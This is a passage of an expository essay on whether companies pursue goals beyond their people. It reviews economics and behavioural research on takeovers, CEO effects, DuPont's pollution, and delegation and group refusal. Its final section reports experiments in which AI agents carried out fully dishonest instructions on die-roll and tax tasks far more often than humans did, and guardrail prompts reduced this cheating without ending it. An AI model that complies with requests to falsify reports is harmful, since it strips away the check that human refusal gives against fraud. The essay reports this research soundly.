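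Jensen and Meckling's theory would fail if a company kept an aim after the contracts and incentives of everyone in it had changed. It would also lose much of its appeal if we could predict companies better by treating them as agents than by studying those contracts, as List believes we can. Lawyers have also objected that the contracts need another party. That party is the company itself, so Jensen and Meckling seem to rely on the legal person they call a fiction. They conceded that their definition had little content of its own, but valued it for drawing attention to contracts. In *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, Gindis describes the definition as partly a response to American politics in the early and mid-1970s, when the social responsibility of business was in dispute.

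### Competition

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how companies could look as if they sought profit even if nobody in them did. He argued that nobody can maximise profit in an uncertain world. One plan may be likely to earn a little, while another might earn or lose a fortune, and neither can be called the profit-maximising plan in advance. But companies that keep losing money disappear, and those that survive may have planned well or simply been lucky.

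Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might admire their foresight. If the stations moved to another road, the traffic would shift too, although no traveller had changed direction. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully reports that it has not changed its workforce. Companies that already used fewer workers for each machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average company ends up using less labour.

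Even a firm's very long survival need not be evidence of purpose, since it could be due to chance. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when their scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Before concluding that a century-old firm has a lasting aim, we would want to know how many similar firms started at the same time.

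Kuipers and Stross rely on this mechanism, which supports persistence mainly as a property of whole industries. In the version where only luck matters, no single company has a goal, because Alchian's travellers, unlike Pettit's robot, never adjust to what they meet. Real companies do adjust, and Alchian did not deny that people in business act with a purpose. He thought that they copy whatever seems to have worked for others, such as a customary mark-up on costs, and sometimes innovate by copying badly. If companies adjust in this way, it is their managers who have the aim of making a profit.

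Selection is also weaker than people often assume. A company needs only some profit to survive, not the highest possible profit, and whether it makes one depends on its actual competitors, which may all be inefficient. A firm that could earn $12 million a year but earns $8 million may last for decades. Its people can spend the other $4 million on private planes, higher wages or a cleaner river, though they would have less to spend if competition were fiercer.

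Alchian's theory would be wrong if companies that neglect profit lasted as long as the rest. It doesn't apply where a government or a rich backer covers a company's losses. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour spreads or even continues. If a company succeeds by accident, its rivals can't tell what to copy, and the company may not do the same thing next year. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) points out that evolutionary economists admire Alchian's paper, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit, though that defence requires selection to have a stronger effect than Alchian claimed.

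### How a company can drift from its shareholders' values

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that many companies should serve their shareholders, but argue that shareholders care about more than the share price. People who pay extra for free-range chicken presumably still care about animals when they buy shares. Friedman would reply that companies should make money and leave shareholders to give it away. This works for charity, but often not when a company's profit and the harm come from the same activity. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings can donate dividends to gun control, but it might be cheaper and more effective for Walmart not to sell high-capacity magazines.

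A hypothetical company's shares are worth $10 each if it is clean and $11 if it pollutes. The pollution does $3 of harm per share to people who own none of the company. Each shareholder gives this harm half as much weight as their own money. In a vote, they would value polluting at $9.50 per share ($11 minus half of $3) and staying clean at $10, so they would choose to stay clean. In general, a shareholder votes for the clean option if the weight they give to harm exceeds the extra profit divided by the harm, which here is one third.

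Now a buyer who is indifferent to the harm offers $10.50 for every share. The offer stands whether or not others accept, and the buyer announces that anyone who holds out will have to sell for $10.25 once the buyer has more than half the shares. A small shareholder faces these choices:

| | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Hold out | A share worth $10 | $10.25 |

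Selling pays more in either case. The shareholder's concern about pollution is worth $1.50 a share, but Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only to the extent that their own choice affects the outcome. If this shareholder's decision has a one in 10,000 chance of settling the matter, the concern counts for about a hundredth of a cent, against a gain of at least 25 cents. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the buyer gets the company and makes it pollute, even though a majority would have voted against polluting.

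Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and in their model it goes only one way. A rich environmentalist who wanted to clean up a polluting company would have to pay $11 a share, and the cleanup would lower each share's value to $10. They assume she would get no lasting satisfaction from preventing the harm to make up for the loss, so she doesn't bid.

The result depends on the model's assumptions about conscience, which experiments on shared responsibility can partly test. Shareholders are assumed to feel responsible in proportion to their holdings, and not to mind owning shares in a dirty company if somebody else chose its policy. A shareholder who asked what would happen if everyone sold would compare the 50-cent gain with the $1.50 and refuse to sell. One who felt guilty about harm she had failed to prevent might buy a dirty company to clean it up, but with these figures she would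 only do so if she already owned more than two thirds of it.

The model also depends on the law. Hart and Zingales write that the United States no longer has unrestricted takeovers of this sort. Delaware court decisions have made it hard to pay holdouts much less than the original bid. Many boards have also adopted "poison pills", defences that in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders give their moral concerns full weight when they vote.

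They think a weaker drift may continue because boards and fund managers wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise share value. When Friedman wrote his article, households owned 80 per cent of publicly traded shares and institutions 16 per cent. By 2017 households owned 27 per cent and institutions 60 per cent, so most savers could express their values to a company only through a fund manager. Rules on shareholder proposals had also kept shareholders from voting on moral questions. In 1951 a federal court upheld the exclusion of a proposal to desegregate Greyhound's buses.

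In this model, the company's aim of staying clean does not last when the shares change hands. The outcome conflicts with what most shareholders want only during the takeover, when most of them oppose pollution. Afterwards the only shareholder is the buyer, who wants the extra profit. Control has passed to someone with fewer scruples, but the company always pursues a goal that somebody holds. This can happen even if the sellers are neither greedy nor deceived, because the rules of the sale favour owners who are indifferent to harm, much as Alchian's market favours companies that make money.

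Hart and Zingales also question the common belief that competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a product costs $6 to make by a dirty method and $8 by a clean one. At a market price of $10, the clean method earns the company $2 less per unit. If dirty rivals push the price down to $7, the dirty method earns only $1 per unit, so shareholders give up less by rejecting it. But at $7 the clean method loses $1 per unit, so shareholders who vote for it are in effect voting to close the factory. The surviving companies would be the dirty ones, as Alchian's argument implies.

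The theory would be wrong if shareholders who had a real vote usually chose money over their stated values, or if buyers made companies cleaner as often as they made them dirtier. Hart and Zingales (2022) report a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social matters, sometimes for changes that may lower a company's market value. This suggests that some shareholders want more than money, and that drift is not inevitable. An individual executive can also resist it, though Friedman would have asked whether the shareholders agreed. In slides for a talk on the theory, Zingales (2019) cites Ed Stack, who ran the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods and said of a decision about gun sales, "I don't really care what the financial implication is".

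Hart and Zingales acknowledge two difficulties with their proposal to let shareholders vote on policy. Managers might present their own interests as ethical concerns, and votes among people with very different values can produce inconsistent results, as in List and Pettit's examples. If shareholders' values differ enough, maximising market value might be the best compromise.

Founders sometimes try to keep a company's goal from drifting by fixing it in the charter. A founder could write "never pollute" into the charter, but founders cannot foresee every choice the company will face, and courts might let later shareholders change the charter. A broad statement of purpose is easier to write but harder to enforce, because American courts rarely overrule directors who have not enriched themselves. In a benefit corporation, the American form that adds a social objective to profit, directors must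 consider that objective. In 2017 Hart and Zingales doubted that founders could make such goals clear and enforceable without making them too rigid. Even a well-written clause has little effect unless a shareholder is willing to sue to enforce it.

Other methods keep like-minded people in charge. The founders of Google and Facebook kept voting control through a special class of shares, and the Carlsberg Foundation holds a large block of shares in the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Letting board members choose their successors often keeps charitable foundations close to their founders' wishes, although it did not do so at the Ford Foundation. Hart and Zingales think this kind of board suits foundations because a foundation's main task is to decide who gets the money. In a business, a board that nobody can remove would protect incompetent managers as well as the founder's values.

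## What company data show about the influence of individual people

If a company has goals of its own, replacing the people who run it should change little about what it does. Galbraith expected roughly this of large corporations, where he thought specialists would keep pursuing growth under any chief executive. Economists and management researchers have since compared thousands of companies under different leaders. Their results are mainly evidence about whether a company's goals persist when its leaders change. They are also some evidence about whether companies resist such changes, since a new chief executive who redirects a company has evidently overcome any resistance there was.

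A change in a company's priorities, such as smaller pay rises and larger dividends, is better evidence about its goals than a change in profits. If profits fall after a gifted manager leaves, the company may be pursuing the same aim with less skill. Continuity is also hard to interpret. If a board replaces one cautious chief executive with another, the company will stay cautious, but perhaps only because the directors like caution.

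It is also hard to tell whether a new chief executive caused the changes that followed their appointment. Boards often appoint a new chief executive because sales have collapsed or because they already want a new strategy, so the same changes might have happened under anybody. Researchers have tried to address this problem by following executives from one company to another, and by studying executives' deaths, illnesses and retirements, whose timing usually has little to do with how the business is doing.

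### Executives who move between companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked slightly more than 500 senior executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They estimated how much each of the roughly 600 companies would normally invest, borrow or pay in dividends in a given year, allowing for its long-run average, the year and circumstances such as its cash flow. They then checked whether deviations from this norm followed an executive to the next company.

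Executives carried their management style from one company to the next to a fair extent. If an executive's first company had made one more acquisition a year than expected, the second tended to make about half an acquisition more than expected. Adding the executives' identities to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 25 to 36 per cent for acquisitions, from 65 to 72 per cent for dividends, and from 91 to 96 per cent for investment. Executives with an MBA tended to follow more aggressive strategies.

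Bertrand and Schoar said they were not estimating the causal effect of executives, because companies don't choose executives at random. A board that has decided to buy up rivals may look for someone with a record of doing so. As a check, they reran the analysis as if each executive had joined the second company three years earlier, and the link between the two companies almost vanished. So the changes came after the executive arrived, although a board might have made its plans earlier and waited for the right person to carry them out.

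A more damaging objection is that the method may find personal styles where there are none. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting managerial "style"* and mostly got weaker results. They then randomly assigned executives in the data to companies where those executives had never worked. These imaginary careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones.

Carow (2024) argues in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables* that this test is useful but can mislead. If few people in the data change companies, shuffling their careers may leave the explanatory power almost intact even when executives differ. He recommends running the same test on simulated data in which executives' influence is known, to see how much shuffling should reduce the explanatory power. His criticism means that Jarosiewicz and Ross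 have not shown that executives lack personal styles, but the percentages Bertrand and Schoar reported are no longer a safe measure of how much those styles matter.

### How much of a chief executive's record is luck

Management researchers use the term "CEO effect" for the share of the variation in companies' profitability that is associated with who the chief executive is. In 2014 Markus Fitza tested how much of this effect could arise by chance. According to Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, he used about 20 years of data on 1,425 American companies and found a CEO effect of 17.7 per cent. He then replaced every company's return on assets (its profit as a percentage of what it owns) with a random number. Over 100 repetitions, the CEO effect still averaged 13.3 per cent. Fitza concluded that only about 4 or 5 per cent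 of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

Random numbers can produce a CEO effect. If you roll a die once for each of ten years and credit the first five rolls to one chief executive and the last five to another, their averages will usually differ. On average, this difference accounts for a ninth of the variation in the rolls, though neither executive affected them. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so their model could fit 2,228 more averages than there were companies. With 20,348 yearly results, these extra averages alone should produce a CEO effect of about 11 per cent, the same figure they got from random numbers.

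Quigley and Graffin argued that Fitza had used the wrong measure. Adjusted R-squared, a standard correction, subtracts the variation a model would explain by chance because it has many categories. With this correction, the CEO effect was 13 per cent in the real data and zero in the random data. They also used a multilevel model, designed for data in which chief executives belong to companies and companies to industries.

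| Share of variation in return on assets | Older method, real data | Older method, random data | Multilevel model, real data | Multilevel model, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Industry | 9.3% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Company | 25.8% | 5.8% | 21.1% | 0.1% |
| Chief executive | 18.0% | 11.0% | 21.8% | 0.1% |
| Unexplained | 44.4% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 99.7% |

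Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that better statistical methods do not solve the problem. With more realistic assumptions about how chance affects performance, he found the CEO effect almost indistinguishable from luck. One reason to take this seriously is that luck can last. Quigley and Graffin drew a fresh random number for every year, but a mining company may have five years of high copper prices under one chief executive and five years of low prices under the next. Neither the correction nor the multilevel model can separate this from a difference in the quality of management.

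Chief executives account for between almost none and about a fifth of the variation in profitability, depending on how one treats luck. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers from 2004 to 2017 and found that the other managers matter too, but less. Quigley (2021) notes that the effect of chief executives also differs between countries, which suggests that it depends partly on how much freedom a country's laws and customs allow them.

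The "company" row is the closest these data come to measuring persistence. It measures how much more profitable some companies remain than others regardless of who runs them, and this effect is about as large as the CEO effect. But a company may owe its advantage to a patent, a well-placed port or a famous brand, none of which is a goal. In the multilevel model, about half of the variation isn't associated with the year, industry, company or CEO.

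### Deaths and hospital stays

Boards don't choose when a chief executive dies unexpectedly, so what follows is less likely to be part of an existing plan. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) covers 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 were sudden, for example from car accidents.

Share prices fell by an average of about 1 per cent over the four days around a chief executive's sudden death, which could easily be chance. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 per cent. Shares tended to fall when the chief executive was under 59 and to rise when he or she was over 65. The gap was widest for founders. Prices fell by an average of 5.9 per cent after young founders died and rose by an average of 7 per cent after old ones did.

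Share price reactions to the news helped predict which companies would fail. Over the next three years, the companies whose shares had done worst had a failure rate 8.5 percentage points higher than similar companies, and those whose shares had done best had a rate 5.7 points lower. Average profitability barely changed after a sudden death, but individual companies' profitability, dividends, cash holdings and sales growth moved up or down more than usual.

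These results may explain why earlier researchers had found so little. *Managers with and without Style* (2013), by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, reported that company policies changed no more than usual after departures unrelated to the company's situation. It did find large changes when the departure was related to the company's situation, especially where the board probably had many candidates to choose from. This suggests that the board often decides on the change and picks someone to make it. Jenter and colleagues point out that the earlier study combined sudden deaths with deaths after an illness. In their own data, profitability changed no more than usual after deaths that followed an illness, perhaps because the company had time to prepare.

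The main weakness of studying deaths is that researchers can compare a chief executive only with a successor. If the board appoints someone very similar, the death has little effect, even if both people had great influence. Share prices also reflect what investors think a company is worth, so they could fall because the successor is expected to pursue the same aim less ably. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, in *Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs*, found that share price reactions to 240 sudden deaths grew between 1950 and 2009. Chief executives may have become more important, or investors may only have come to believe so.

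Hospital stays let researchers study a chief executive's influence without the added effect of a successor, because the same person leaves and comes back. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used data on 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012 to compare results when chief executives were in hospital with results at other times. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, and they fell further in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that rely on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

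Most of these companies were small or medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen taught. A firm with 30 staff may depend on its head in a way that Peugeot does not. The results show that companies need their chief executive's work, which is evidence against their being self-sufficient, but they provide little evidence about companies' aims. A bakery's bread may get worse when the baker is ill, even though the shop still aims to sell good bread.

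### Managers' values and workers' pay

Wages show priorities better, because two equally productive companies can divide the proceeds differently. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) studied what happened when a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without. They examined 1,300 such changes at listed American companies and 2,366 at Danish companies of all sizes. They compared the companies in each country with similar ones that kept chief executives without business degrees.

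| Five years after the change | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay, compared with similar companies | 6% lower | 3% lower |
| Labour share | 5 percentage points lower | 3 percentage points lower |

The labour share is the part of a company's value added (roughly, its sales minus the materials and services it buys) that goes to its workers. If a company adds $100 million of value a year and pays its workers $65 million of it, a 5-point drop in the labour share would cost them $5 million a year. Employment, investment and output grew no faster than before, so the companies were not using the money to expand. Return on assets rose by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries. Most American workers took no cut in cash pay, but their wages grew more slowly.

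A company might appoint a business graduate as chief executive because it already plans to hold down wages. Acemoglu and colleagues checked for this and found that pay was not already falling behind before the change of chief executive. The results were similar when they looked only at cases where the previous chief executive had retired, or in Denmark had either retired or died. They also compared American companies by how many business graduates were among their outside directors, because boards with more of them were more likely to choose a business graduate when the old chief executive retired. Companies with such boards had not been on a different path before the retirement, but pay fell behind afterwards.

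This last method assumes that the directors affect pay only through the chief executive they choose. This may be wrong, because directors with business degrees might also encourage a new chief executive of any background to control costs. The effect would then come partly from the board, but still from the training and values of particular people.

Danish export data show more directly how chief executives with and without business degrees differ. When foreign demand for a company's products rose for reasons outside its control, those without business degrees shared some of the gain with workers, whose wages rose by 1.7 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in value added per worker. Under business graduates, wages did not rise. When demand fell, both groups behaved alike, presumably because it is hard to cut people's pay.

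Acemoglu and colleagues think business schools taught managers to treat wages as a cost to reduce and to put shareholders first, an idea they trace to Friedman and to Jensen and Meckling. The 2022 version of *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree to test whether the schools change people or merely attract those who already think this way. It concluded that the education itself had an effect. However, the estimates come from companies that appointed a business graduate and may not apply to those that never would.

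These findings count against the view that every company has a fixed goal of maximising profit. Many companies had shared their gains with workers for years and stopped when a business graduate took charge. But the findings also suggest how an aim can persist in a company without belonging to it. The share of employees at listed American firms who worked for a company run by a business graduate rose from 35 per cent in the 1980s to about 55 per cent by the late 2010s. As more candidates have the same training, a board can replace one with another and see no change in policy, because both learned the same aim in their education.

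Chief executives' attitudes can change in office, too. *CEO Social Preferences and Layoffs* (Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier, 2023) found that new chief executives of listed American companies dismiss more workers than their predecessors, and that these layoffs raise share prices. They become more reluctant to dismiss people as they form more connections inside the company, and layoffs also seem to shorten their own lives. So a company's willingness to make profitable layoffs depends partly on how well its chief executive knows the people who would lose their jobs.

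### Profit that companies leave uncollected

In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow showed that many large retailers fail to collect profits that are easy to reach, which suggests that profit is not every company's real goal. They used checkout records to study prices at 73 American supermarket, drugstore and general merchandise chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, whether the customers were rich or poor and whether or not a competitor was nearby.

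DellaVigna and Gentzkow used past price changes to estimate how sensitive each store's customers were to price, then calculated the most profitable price for each store. In a simple version of the calculation, if a product costs the chain *c* and a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by *e* per cent, the most profitable price is *c* × *e*/(*e* − 1). For an item that costs the chain $2, that price is $3.33 where *e* is 2.5 and $3.00 where customers are more sensitive to price and *e* is 3. A chain that charges $3.15 in both places is about 5 per cent away from the most profitable price in each, but loses less than 1 per cent of its profit on the item.

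DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that small losses like this added up to about $16 million a year for the median chain. People in the industry often attributed uniform prices to managers' inertia or to concern for the chain's image. The estimate leaves out the cost of annoying customers, so some of the $16 million may not have been available if customers would resent paying more than people in the next town.

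Average prices differed between chains broadly as one would expect from companies seeking profit, but prices within a chain did not vary as that goal would predict. Shareholders would presumably have liked the extra money, so where inertia was the cause, the companies were doing something that many of their members did not want. This mild divergence looks more like a habit that nobody had changed than a rival goal. A loss of 1 per cent is also too small for competition to force a quick change.

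### When pollution pays

The chemical company DuPont gave more weight to profit, with much worse results. For decades its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, released PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, into the air and the Ohio River. By 1984 the company knew that PFOA harmed laboratory animals and had reached local drinking water. Managers met that year to discuss ways to reduce the emissions and decided that none was economically attractive. According to a note of the meeting, they expected the legal and medical departments to want the emissions eliminated altogether. Researchers later found probable links between PFOA and several diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

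The pollution eventually cost DuPont around a billion dollars, but Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales estimated in a 2017 paper that the decision to pollute made financial sense in advance as long as the chance of being caught was below about one in five. Using internal documents that had come out in lawsuits, they ruled out ignorance, bad luck and poor oversight by the board as explanations.

A hypothetical example shows how polluting can save a company money even when it risks a much larger bill later. Suppose a company can avoid polluting by spending $20 million now, and would otherwise face a bill of $1 billion in 30 years if anyone found out. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, it could cover that bill by setting aside about $100 million today. Polluting therefore saves the company money unless the risk of discovery is more than 20 per cent ($20 million divided by $100 million). Without the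 30-year delay, a risk of just over 2 per cent would be enough to deter the company.

Shapira and Zingales blamed the failure of deterrence partly on DuPont's control of the information that courts, regulators and customers needed. Their study covers a single case, which they could examine closely only because it ended in court. Other companies may have faced similar choices and spent the money. The documents also do not show anyone working out the odds as Shapira and Zingales did.

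DuPont kept using PFOA for nearly three decades after the meeting, under several chief executives. This is some evidence of persistence, and the expected objections of the lawyers and doctors suggest that the policy also continued despite opposition from some people inside the company. But other managers supported it at each stage, and each new chief executive had a strong reason to continue, because stopping would have cost money and might have drawn attention to what the company had already done. In Hart and Zingales's theory, a company drifts towards harm when it passes to less scrupulous owners, but DuPont continued using PFOA without a takeover.

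### How long companies last

A company's aims can outlast its people only if the company does. The law allows a corporation to exist forever, but few last very long. A 2015 study by Madeleine Daepp and three colleagues covered more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared from the records within ten years of being listed, regardless of industry.

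The analysis accounted for companies that were still trading when the records ended, whose full lifespans were unknown. The risk of disappearing was roughly the same every year, so an old company was about as likely to disappear as a young one. With a half-life of ten years, about 7 per cent of companies disappear each year. Of 1,000 companies that list their shares at the same time, about 500 would be left after ten years, 31 after fifty, and one after a century.

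If companies had anything like a drive to survive and got better at it with experience, their risk of leaving the stock market should fall with age. A constant risk fits better with Alchian's suggestion that a few very old firms would exist even if survival were mostly luck. However, a company that leaves the stock market has not necessarily ended. Many of the companies in the study had merged or been bought, and their factories, staff and way of doing things may have carried on under another name. The study also could not track companies' aims.

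The typical listed company lasts about ten years, which is too short to show much persistence. Executives in Bertrand and Schoar's study stayed at each company for a little over five years on average, so ten years covers only about two such terms. The Dutch East India Company lasted 197 years. At the rate Daepp and her colleagues found, only about one company in a million would survive that long, but the Dutch East India Company was helped by a state monopoly and an army, which few companies have had.

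## Experiments and episodes of refusal inside organisations

DuPont could keep using PFOA only while engineers ran the plant, chemists tested the water and lawyers answered the complaints. If enough of them had refused, managers would have had to stop or find replacements. No company so far has been self-sufficient, because all have needed willing staff. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, this need is one of the things that keep institutions tolerable. But it restrains a company only if people refuse and their refusal stops something. Organisations can make both less likely by letting people hand an unpleasant decision to someone else, or by dividing it among so many people that nobody feels responsible for the result.

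### Handing the decision to someone else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decision-maker, a deputy and two bystanders. The decision-maker could divide 20 points equally, or keep 9, give the deputy 9 and leave each bystander 1. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs, then about $2.40. In one version the decision-maker could instead hand the choice to the deputy, who could not decline it. In another they could leave it to a die roll with a 40 per cent chance of the unfair split. One bystander could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

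| How the unfair split came about | Points the decision-maker lost | Points the deputy lost |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decision-maker delegated and the deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decision-maker left it to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A decision-maker who picked the unfair split kept 4.73 points on average, after losing 4.27 of 9 to punishment, slightly less than one who shared equally. One who delegated to the deputy could expect 5.93, because 40 per cent of deputies chose the unfair split and took most of the punishment. Only 17 per cent of decision-makers delegated when bystanders could not punish, compared with 56 per cent when they could. In a version with ten rounds, decision-makers delegated more often as they gained experience, and bystanders did not come to blame them more.

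Even so, delegation did not make the groups less fair. When bystanders could punish, 61 per cent of groups ended with an equal split if delegation was possible, compared with 63 per cent if it wasn't. Twelve of the 20 deputies who received the decision shared equally, so they still limited unfair outcomes.

Deputies chose the unfair split more often, in 18 of 28 cases, in a version where the decision-maker could share equally or delegate but could not personally choose the unfair split. They may have taken the delegation as a hint about what the decision-maker wanted, or expected less blame, since bystanders did punish them less. With so few deputies, the difference could also be due to chance.

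Unlike these decision-makers, an employer can choose the deputy. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher explain that the person who delegates feels less responsible, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. Repeated hiring also lets an employer replace a generous agent and keep a stingy one, so an employer might soon have replaced the 12 fair deputies in Zurich.

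Some firms openly sell the service of taking the blame for unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a supplier of temporary executives to companies in financial trouble, which advertised that an outsider could make such decisions and then leave. The advertisement said the permanent managers could then take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings". The laboratory experiments involved small sums and strangers who would never work together, so they are better evidence of the direction in which delegation shifts blame than of how much blame it shifts in a real company.

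### One person among eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, gave 124 people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. These participants first watched a video of four mice being killed with gas. Each then decided alone, and 46 per cent took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group. Each person could take €10, but if even one did, all eight mice would die. In these groups, 58.6 per cent of people took the money, and every mouse died. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment.

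No group saved its mice, mainly because the rule required eight refusals. Even if people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone, a group would have had less than one chance in a hundred of containing eight refusers. If one refusal had been enough to save all the mice, nearly every group would have saved them.

Companies have tasks of both kinds. Suppose eight employees receive a harmful order, and each decides independently whether to refuse.

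| Chance that each person refuses | Chance that the order fails if any one willing person can carry it out | Chance that the order fails if all eight must take part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically none | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 43% | Practically certain |

A manager who needs routine code written can ask any of several programmers, but an accounting fraud may need the finance director, the lawyers and the auditors to go along. Given time, however, the company can replace anyone who refuses. Andrew Fastow was the finance chief of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding huge losses. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying later that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", though he added that this did not excuse him.

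To explain the results, Falk and colleagues assume that most people weigh the money against the harm multiplied by the chance that their own choice would prevent it. Someone who would need €30 to let eight mice die would refuse €10 when deciding alone. In a group where the mice are saved only if everybody refuses, the same person might see a one in four chance that all the others would refuse. They would then value the harm at €7.50, a quarter of €30, and take the €10.

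People's choices mostly fit this account. Participants who thought their decision was unlikely to matter took the money more often, although 17.9 per cent of those who were certain it made no difference still refused. Hart and Zingales make a similar assumption about shareholders in a takeover. The experiment supports that assumption for most people, but suggests that a minority would refuse however little their votes counted.

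The groups also come close to divergence. Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9 per cent of participants would have let eight mice die for €10 if deciding alone. If that is right, most members would have given up €10 to prevent the outcome their group produced. But a group of eight strangers had no aim, so nothing pursued that outcome. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how moral concern varies from person to person.

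Falk and colleagues repeated the test with a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. The share who chose the €10 was 39.7 per cent among people deciding alone and 58.3 per cent in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation. In an unexpected second round, the group figure rose to about 71 per cent, while the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed. People in the groups seem to have concluded that restraint was pointless after watching others give in or learning that the donation had failed.

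In another version, 240 people decided one after another, knowing what the earlier members of their group had done. In the first round, about a third of those who found the donation intact took the money, compared with about 95 per cent of those who found it already destroyed. An employee who joins a project that colleagues have already started is in much the same position, with the added pressure of a salary and a boss.

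Unlike employees, the participants in Bonn could not talk to one another or agree to refuse together. But discussion doesn't always make groups gentler. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between how groups deal with other groups and how individuals deal with other individuals, in situations where each side had reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive. The difference was larger when group members decided jointly instead of separately, when participants could communicate freely, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was smaller against opponents who repaid each move in kind than against opponents who always cooperated.

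Wildschut and colleagues link this pattern to greater fear and greed between groups. A board planning its response to a rival makes a joint decision about a severe conflict, so directors might approve a plan they would find too aggressive in their private dealings. However, laboratory groups are usually small and temporary, and harder competition isn't always harmful, since customers may benefit when two companies stop cooperating on prices.

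### Machines that receive dishonest instructions

In all these experiments, a human carried out the decision and could object to it. The behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and his colleagues tested mach可ine agents instead, in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

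Most of the experiments used a die-roll task, in which participants reported the number they saw and earned more money for higher numbers. Others used a tax game in which people could keep more money by underreporting their income. Both tasks put a person in the position of a manager who can gain from a false report and can get somebody else to write it.

In the first set of experiments, people cheated more often when their instructions to a machine were less explicit. According to Scientific American, about 5 per cent were dishonest when they reported the die rolls themselves. Roughly a quarter cheated when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, such as which number to report after each roll, and about half did when they chose the data it would learn from. When they only told the machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, more than four fifths asked for some dishonesty.

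A person who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" is giving an instruction to lie. Moving a control towards "maximise profit" can have the same effect without the person having to spell out the lie. Long before AI, company managers could also benefit from fraud without ordering it, by giving sales staff an impossible target and not asking how they would meet it.

Köbis and colleagues then let people write instructions in ordinary language. According to Neuroscience News, participants wrote them for both a human agent and a large language model, and there was some evidence that they asked the AI for more dishonesty. The difference was larger in how the human and AI agents responded to a request to cheat as much as possible.

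| Task | Human agents who complied fully | Machine agents that complied fully |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

The gap would matter more in a company, where a fraud often needs several people to comply. If three people each had the 42 per cent chance of complying from the die-roll task, the fraud would go ahead about 7 per cent of the time. With three machines at 93 per cent, it would go ahead 80 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the agents decide independently. Three copies of one model would probably tend to make the same choice, so a company that used them in all three posts would in effect have only one check.

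PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* suggests that machines may have complied less in the tax game because the subject of taxes triggered stronger built-in cautions. Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails, messages meant to discourage cheating that ranged from general appeals to ethical conduct to an explicit ban on misreporting in the task at hand. They put these messages either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or in the user's request. A specific ban in the user's request worked best, but usually did not stop the cheating completely.

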